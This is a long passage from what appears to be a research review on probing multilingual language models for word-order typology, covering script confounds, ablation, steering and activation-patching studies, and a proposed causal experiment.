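A more direct test keeps the probe fixed and changes its input. Researchers train a word-order probe on ordinary text in many languages, leaving out Hindi and its relatives, and then apply it to several versions of the same Hindi sentences. Suppose most of the Latin-script languages in training are VO, and a probe relying on script has learned from some other language to associate Devanagari with OV order. The table shows the expected results.

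| Version of the Hindi text | Probe relies on script | Probe relies on words and endings | Probe relies on word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | OV | OV | OV |
| Romanized | VO | OV | OV |
| Words shuffled | OV | OV | No clear answer |
| Objects moved after their verbs | OV | OV | VO |

The version with swapped word order is the most informative, because a probe that responds to word order should reverse its answer. A program can make the swaps in a treebank. The romanized version is useful only if the model recognises the words, so Gemma-2-9B is a better choice than Llama-3.2-1B.

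Researchers can compare probe accuracy on ordinary and shuffled text at every layer. If accuracy on ordinary text rises with depth while accuracy on shuffled text stays flat, the deeper layers have made information about order more accessible. If both accuracies rise together, the increase comes from something that survives shuffling. A small drop on shuffled text is ambiguous, since models rarely encounter such text and may process it poorly for other reasons. Swapping only objects and verbs disturbs the text less.

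### Languages with two scripts

Romanized Hindi from a conversion program is unusual text. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use Latin and Cyrillic letters interchangeably, and the two correspond almost perfectly. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses 30 sets of sentences to compare the SAE features active in each script, in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The scripts share no tokens in these models. The table gives the average similarity over all models and the tested layers.

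| Pair of sentences | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

A paraphrase in the same script had a similarity of about 0.54, so changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. The similarity between the two script versions of a sentence grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

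These results may be compatible with the fragmentation that Verma and colleagues reported, because the two studies counted different things. Karne counted every feature active at the last token of a sentence. Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond selectively to a few languages, and they applied their measure to romanized text that models rarely see in training. A model could represent most of a sentence's content the same way in both scripts and still have a small set of units tied to each script.

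Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found further evidence of shared content in *RomanLens*. They ran Gemma-2-9B on a prompt to translate a Hindi word into Italian, then inserted the activations at that word into a second prompt, which asked for the translation of a different word from Malayalam. The model was almost equally likely to produce the Hindi word's Italian translation whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. But neither study tested grammar, and a model can share the concept of an elephant between scripts without sharing a representation of word order.

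Running the entropy measure on Serbian would show whether language-associated units still separate when both of its scripts are common in training. Uzbek is a better test than Serbian for a word-order probe. It is an OV language written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and most large languages in either script are VO, so a probe that relied on script would misclassify Uzbek as VO in both.

Pairs of related languages can serve the same purpose, but only if researchers check how script and typology correlate. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) compares forms of training input using English–Spanish, Russian–Polish, Hindi–Urdu and Tamil–Malayalam. The languages in each of the last three pairs are related but written in different scripts. Across all four pairs, however, the languages in Latin and Cyrillic script are all VO and the rest are OV, so a word-order probe could again score well by detecting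 script alone.

### Unrelated languages with one script

The opposite design keeps the script constant and varies the grammar. Turkish, Basque, Quechua and Oromo are OV, while Indonesian, Vietnamese, Yoruba and Finnish are VO. All eight use Latin letters and belong to different families, counting Basque as a family of its own, so neither script nor ancestry separates the two groups. A perfect separation would reach p = 0.029 if researchers had chosen the probe and layer in advance.

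The design has two weaknesses. Models have probably seen much less Quechua and Oromo than Finnish or Turkish, so a poor score may reflect a lack of training text. The languages also differ in other features that correlate with word order, such as the use of suffixes, so the swapped sentences described above are needed.

### Models that read pixels

Pixel language models take images of text as input and have no fixed vocabulary of tokens. This removes the sharp break between tokens of different scripts, but the shapes of the letters still identify the script. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz et al., 2026) trained such encoders on up to 16 languages and measured how well each layer distinguished languages when the meaning of the sentences was the same. The input layer did so almost perfectly. The score then dropped sharply and partly recovered in the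 middle layers, but script remained identifiable at every layer. The models represented four languages absent from their training data much like training languages in the same script, which were usually also related to them, so pixel input alone does not separate script from language family.

Pixel models are more useful for showing how the form of the input affects the shape of a layer curve. Kesen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the grammatical person of a word and its number of grammatical tags. Probe scores started low in the pixel models and rose with depth, whereas they were high from the early layers in XLM-R, which receives tokens. *Pixology* (2024) likewise found that syntactic information appears in higher layers in a pixel model than in BERT, because the lower layers first process the surface form of the text. Some of the rise in a pixel model's scores therefore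 comes from the model recognising the text.

A milder version of this may affect Llama. Its newer tokenizers split Devanagari characters into pieces as small as single bytes, according to Gurgurov and colleagues, while common English words are single tokens. Llama's early layers would then have to assemble Hindi words before they could do much with Hindi grammar. This fits the low early scores of Llama's neurons, which Verma and colleagues attribute partly to the tokenizer. Researchers could test this by repeating the probe on languages whose words the tokenizer leaves mostly whole. If the curve starts higher and rises less, part of the original rise came from assembling words.

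## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A word-order probe could pass every check described so far even if the model makes no use of what the probe reads. Testing this requires changing the activations while the model is running and seeing whether its output changes as expected for that property. Verma and colleagues did change activations, but they were not testing grammar.

### Why a readable property may have no effect

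After the subject of a Hindi sentence, a model has to predict whether an object or a verb comes next. Patterns specific to Hindi, such as which endings tend to come before verbs, may be enough for this. A probe could still separate Hindi and Japanese from English and Spanish in the same layer, using a difference that doesn't affect the prediction.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Probe scores alone would therefore have misidentified the layers where these vectors affect the answer.

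In a decoder's last layer, a probe could also find word order that the model no longer uses. No attention follows that layer, so a token's vector there affects only the prediction of the next token. An average over all tokens can still show the language's word order clearly, long after the model has determined where the verb goes.

A readable pattern may also be left over from an earlier stage of training, when it had more influence on the model's predictions. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) suggests that this may be true of attention heads in GPT-2 small that link verbs to their subjects.

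Even when a model uses a property, the direction that best separates the classes may work poorly for changing the model's behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. Adding the direction with the strongest linear separation at layer 12 scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of successful control and caused refusals and repetition. Adding a different direction, the average of separate probes for each type of conflict, scored 0.530.

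### Removing, replacing and steering

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether two small decoders use a direction that separates two languages, and the study illustrates two of the main methods. To remove a direction d from an activation vector h, researchers compute

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where d has length 1 and μ is the average activation at that layer. Every token then has the same value along d, and everything at right angles to d stays as it was. To steer, they add the direction instead:

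h′ = h + αΔd

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d and α sets the strength. Srivastav also pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese at layer 18 produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random directions.

The third method is to replace chosen activations with zeros, with their average over other text, or with the values they take when the model processes a different input. The last of these is called activation patching.

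Each method can give misleading results. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that removal may be incomplete, or may damage other properties that correlate with the target. For example, removing a word-order direction might also remove information about postpositions, and the model would then write worse Hindi for a reason unrelated to verbs.

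Redundancy causes the opposite error, because removing one copy of information that a model stores in several places may change nothing. In Srivastav's experiment, removing the language direction from Qwen's early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output at its starting value of 89%. Removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and the output reverted mostly to English. Yet steering from Chinese to English worked smoothly in the middle layers. A researcher who had tried only removal in those layers would have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

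Replacing activations can give later layers combinations of values that never occur in ordinary processing, so the output may get worse regardless of what those activations represent. Steering has the same problem at high strengths. Steering at Qwen's last layer often produced repetitive text, and in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct even random directions caused some drift between languages. Steering also shows only that a direction can influence the output, and the model may not normally rely on it.

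Word order poses a further difficulty because changing the output language also changes the grammar. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) switched the output language in up to 90% of cases by changing a single SAE feature. When the output switches from English to Japanese, verbs move to the end of the clause, but that is not evidence that the feature represents verb position.

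### Ablating neurons that survive shuffling

Verma and colleagues ablated sets of feed-forward neurons in all layers at once and measured perplexity on the first 100 sentences per language from FLORES+. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They report the ratio of perplexity after ablation to perplexity before. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model.

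The first sets, from the word-shuffling experiment, contain the neurons that the entropy measure selected for a language on both ordinary and shuffled text. Verma and colleagues set these neurons to zero. Each cell gives the perplexity ratio for these neurons, followed by the ratio for random ones.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 3.05 / 0.31 |
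| Hindi | 2.79 / 1.06 | 4.35 / 1.02 | 1.11 / 0.95 |
| French | 1.12 / 1.03 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 1.55 / 0.95 |
| Chinese | 1.22 / 0.96 | 1.24 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.15 |

Ablation had a large and specific effect for Hindi in the two Llama models. The other results are weaker. In Llama-3-8B, ablation slightly lowered perplexity on English and made no difference on French compared with ablating random neurons. In Gemma, the effect for Hindi did not differ significantly from its control.

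The random controls vary widely in Gemma. In the Llama models, ablating random neurons gave perplexity ratios between 0.95 and 1.06. In Gemma, the ratios for Chinese ranged from 0.15 with one random set to 3.15 with another, which was matched to the neurons selected only on unshuffled text. With controls this variable, a ratio of 0.84 or 1.55 for a chosen set is hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues report very small p-values, but their tests compare 100 sentences under one chosen set and one control, so they do not show how much the control ratio would vary over many random draws.

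Verma and colleagues report both the change in perplexity and the ratio, which together imply that Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,350 on English before any ablation. Models of this size usually have a perplexity in the tens on ordinary English text. With such an unusually high starting point, perplexity has a lot of room to fall after an arbitrary change, which makes ratios below 1 less surprising.

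### Ablating neurons tied to a script

The other sets came from the romanization experiment. Some neurons were selected for a language in both native and romanized text, and others only in native text. For these sets, Verma and colleagues replaced the activations with average values instead of setting them to zero. They used the neurons' averages on English text for Hindi sentences, and their averages on Hindi text for English sentences.

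| Model | Language | Selected in both scripts | Selected in native script only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | English | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |

In Llama-3-8B, replacing the neurons specific to native Hindi raised perplexity almost eightfold, while replacing the neurons shared between scripts had little effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the neurons specific to native Hindi cut Hindi perplexity to less than a third. Verma and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller model often switching from Hindi to fluent English, which it assigns a higher probability. This explanation works only if they calculated perplexity on text that the model generated, because a model that favored English would have higher perplexity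 on a fixed Hindi sentence. They do not say which text they used.

The English rows can't be interpreted in the same way as the Hindi rows because romanization leaves English text unchanged. English neurons are in the "native script only" set solely because romanizing the other languages changed the selection.

Verma and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from these results in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they conclude that the neurons necessary for generation are the ones that stay the same when the script or the word order changes. In the appendix, they conclude that neurons invariant to romanization are not causally important, and that neurons related to script matter most. The romanization results for the Llama models fit the appendix better. Gemma's Hindi result fits neither conclusion well, since replacing the shared neurons more than doubled perplexity.

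The conflict comes partly from using the word "invariance" for two different things. Neurons that respond to Devanagari survive shuffling but disappear under romanization, so they are "invariant" in one experiment and "sensitive" in the other. Both experiments are compatible with a simpler claim, that these models need their script-related neurons to write Hindi. The generated text supports this claim, because the models mixed Devanagari and Latin letters within single words when Verma and colleagues ablated the neurons that survive shuffling. In Gemma the text stayed fluent, and they concluded that these neurons were not responsible for syntactic behaviour.

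The experiments did not use typological probe scores to choose the neurons in any of these sets. They measured perplexity, with some inspection of the generated text, but did not measure grammatical choices such as where to put the verb. They therefore did not test whether the models use the typological information that becomes more accessible in deeper layers.

### Subtracting a language's average vector

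Choenni and Shutova's experiment came closer to typology, but they tested its effect on the probe, not on the model. They subtracted each language's average vector from its sentence vectors, and accuracy dropped sharply for word order and the other features. In mBERT, it fell to between 33% and 63% on all 25 features, including those where it had been 100%.

The probes were not retrained on the changed vectors, since a retrained probe might have learned to compensate for the missing information. But after the subtraction all languages have the same average vector, so the probes would fail on any language-level label, including one assigned at random.

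Choenni and Shutova then subtracted one language's average from the vectors of all the other languages:

vᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ − ūₓ

Here uᵢⱼ is the vector of sentence j in language i, and ūₓ is the average vector of another language x. When x was Spanish, the probes tended to fail on languages that share Spanish's value for a feature and to keep working on languages with a different value. The pattern held for every choice of x and in both mBERT and XLM-R. They conclude that the models encode typological properties jointly across languages.

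Much of this pattern follows from the probe being accurate. Suppose a linear probe gives each language a score and labels positive scores VO. Spanish has a score of 3, French 2 and Marathi −2. Subtracting the Spanish vector lowers every score by 3, so French drops to −1 and gets the wrong label, while Marathi drops to −5 and keeps the right one. The probe becomes less accurate on languages that share Spanish's label because their scores started on the same side of its boundary. A probe that had learned random labels for whole families would tend to give the same result. Choenni and Shutova's probe had a small hidden layer, so this arithmetic applies to it only approximately.

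One of their examples shows that the effect follows the probe's prediction rather than the label. They label Spanish as a language that forms yes-or-no questions without a particle, but the probe misclassified it as using one. When they subtracted the Spanish vector, the languages whose performance fell were those with question particles.

The results were also similar at every layer tested, including layer 0, so the pattern can arise before the model has processed any word order. The experiment is good evidence that languages with the same feature value lie in a similar direction, as measured by the probe. To test whether the model uses this direction, researchers would have to subtract the vector inside the model and run the remaining layers.

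### Grammar that models share across languages

Evidence that models share and use grammatical representations is stronger for properties that vary within a language, such as number and tense. For example, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and their co-authors identified, for each language and concept, the 32 SAE features with the most estimated influence on a probe for the concept. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

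When they ablated every feature shared by at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore rely mostly on a small set of widely shared features. So far, these tests concern the probes, as Choenni and Shutova's did.

They then tried to change the model's output as it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single shared feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation, for example to turn present tense into past, and then ran a probe on the finished translation in a separate pass without the intervention. One feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, usually without altering the other two, but for some concepts it was often not enough. They chose the features by hand and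 tuned the strength for each concept and language, and strong interventions sometimes produced nonsense. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on the probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

Sharing varied between concepts. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that Brinkmann and colleagues found little sharing for negation and did not test whether those features affect the output.

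In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons shared across 43 languages in mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, covering 14 grammatical categories, including number, case and tense. For each language and category, they found the 50 neurons in the last layer that best predicted the category. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their 50 neurons. Two random sets of 50 among mBERT's 768 neurons would share about 6.5%.

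The overlap depended heavily on the category. For number, it was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs in mBERT and 74% in the larger XLM-R. For mood, the figures were 0% and 5%. Languages shared more neurons when they were related, had similar syntax or had more training text.

Comparing the overlap between neuron sets with that of random sets may be too lenient a test. A few neurons with unusually large or variable activations could help predict almost anything, and would then appear in many of the sets. Comparing the sets for different categories would test for this. Brinkmann and colleagues did so for SAE features and found an average overlap of 13.9% between different concepts, although masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Stańczak and colleagues probed only the last layer and did not intervene in the models, so their results do not show whether the models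 use what the probe finds or whether anything changes with depth.

### From agreement to word order

The causal study by Boguraev and colleagues goes further, because it moves an intervention from one language to another. Take the phrase "The man near the cabinet", which the model should continue with "is". They learned a direction a such that moving the activation b along it, to the value it has for "The men near the cabinet", makes the model prefer "are":

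b′ = b + ((s − b)·a) a

Here s is the activation for the plural sentence. They then used the same direction on the matching Italian sentences to see whether the model would switch from *è* to *sono*. In all three constructions they studied, the transferred interventions had significantly more effect than in two controls, one with unrelated words in place of the verb forms and one with a different construction.

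Transfer fell at every position in the sentence as the distance between two languages' lang2vec syntax labels grew. Belonging to the same language family had less consistent effects. But 12 of the 15 languages are Indo-European, and syntactic distance correlates with differences in script and vocabulary, so typology may not be the only cause.

Verb-object order is harder to test this way because, unlike number, it does not vary within a language. *Separating Syntax from Language* partly gets around this by using activation patching during translation. In one example, the models had to continue a French translation of "I saw the green car", where the next word should be the noun *voiture*. The researchers replaced the activations with those from a Dutch translation about a red chair, where an adjective comes next.

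Patching early layers of Llama 3 8B changed nothing. From layer 14, patching made *verte*, French for "green", the most likely next word. The model was still writing about a green car in French but put the adjective first, as Dutch does. From layer 17 it produced the Dutch word for "green", and from layer 19 the Dutch word for "red". Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to steering word order separately from language.

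The evidence is weakest for the order of object and verb. Word order switched at an earlier layer than language in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama 3 on the sentences that contrast Chinese, English and Russian with Japanese and Turkish, where both switched at layer 14. Changing word order alone generally had modest effects, and the effects were negligible in mGPT, the smallest of the three models. The patched activations may also contain only a plan for the next word, such as "an adjective comes next". A model can form such a plan separately in each language without representing the property that adjective-first languages share.

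### A more decisive experiment

A direct test would use the direction that a typological probe finds to change word order in languages from other families. Researchers could run the test at every layer.

1. Find the direction. At each layer, average the activations of each language, then subtract the average of the VO families from the average of the OV families. Use only some of the families, such as those of Japanese, Korean and Turkish against those of Indonesian, Vietnamese and Finnish. The weights of a linear probe give a second candidate, which is worth testing because the best separator may steer badly.
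2. Choose test languages from families that played no part in the first step. Hindi and Spanish are a useful pair because they are related but have different orders. Rotate the families so that each is tested in turn.
3. Measure a grammatical choice. Prepare pairs of sentences with the same words in two orders. In Turkish, *kadın pencereyi kapatır* ("woman window closes") could be paired with *kadın kapatır pencereyi*. The preference is D = log P(OV version) − log P(VO version), where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence.
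4. Intervene while the model processes the test sentences. Remove the direction, then steer along it both ways, and record the change in D each time.
5. Repeat everything with control directions that change the activations by the same amount at the same layer.

The test must compare each language with its own preference before the intervention, because models do not treat the orders equally. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) found that models trained on large amounts of text do better on subject-verb-object languages, an advantage associated with the amount and quality of training data. Any damage to a model might therefore push it towards VO order. Srivastav's models reverted to English when they lost the language direction, which could produce the same shift. Steering Spanish towards OV order is thus a better test than steering Hindi towards VO.

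The minimum control is a random direction. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space with 2,048 dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. A stricter control is a direction built in the same way as the word-order direction, but from labels assigned at random to whole language families. It separates real groups of languages, so it includes differences in script, vocabulary and ancestry. If it shifts D as much as the word-order direction does, the effect is not specific to word order.

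Steering strength also has to suit each layer. Because activations are smaller in early layers, a steering vector of fixed length would change them proportionally more than later ones. Scaling the vector to the distance between the average OV and VO activations at each layer solves this, though researchers should also report the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length.

Researchers can detect side effects of steering by measuring perplexity on ordinary text, subject-verb number agreement, and the language of the generated text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered English tense and aspect, and tested whether steering one changed the other and how much it changed perplexity. For word order, the most useful check is whether steering also swaps prepositions and postpositions. If it does, the direction may represent a cluster of correlated features.

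Finally, researchers can train a direction to change word order in the first group of languages, as Boguraev and colleagues did for agreement, and then apply that direction to the second group. This suggests how large an effect is possible at each layer. The table shows how to read the results if the probe's scores on unseen families rise with depth.

| Effect of the probe's direction on word order in unseen families | Interpretation |
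|---|---|
| Rises with depth, well above both controls | Deeper layers make word order easier to read, and the model can use it in that form |
| Strongest in the middle layers, absent in late ones | The late rise in probe scores reflects information that no longer affects word order |
| Present only in relatives of the training languages | The direction depends on ancestry or shared words |
| No larger than for random family labels | The direction separates groups of languages in general |
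| Absent, but the trained direction works | The model shares a representation of word order that the probe did not find |
| Absent for both directions | No sign of a shared representation, though the model may store the information redundantly |

If the direction has no effect at a single layer, researchers should also remove it from all later layers at once, in case the model restores the information from other tokens. The statistics should again treat each family as one data point. If each of 12 test families were equally likely to shift either way, ten or more would shift as predicted about 1.9% of the time.
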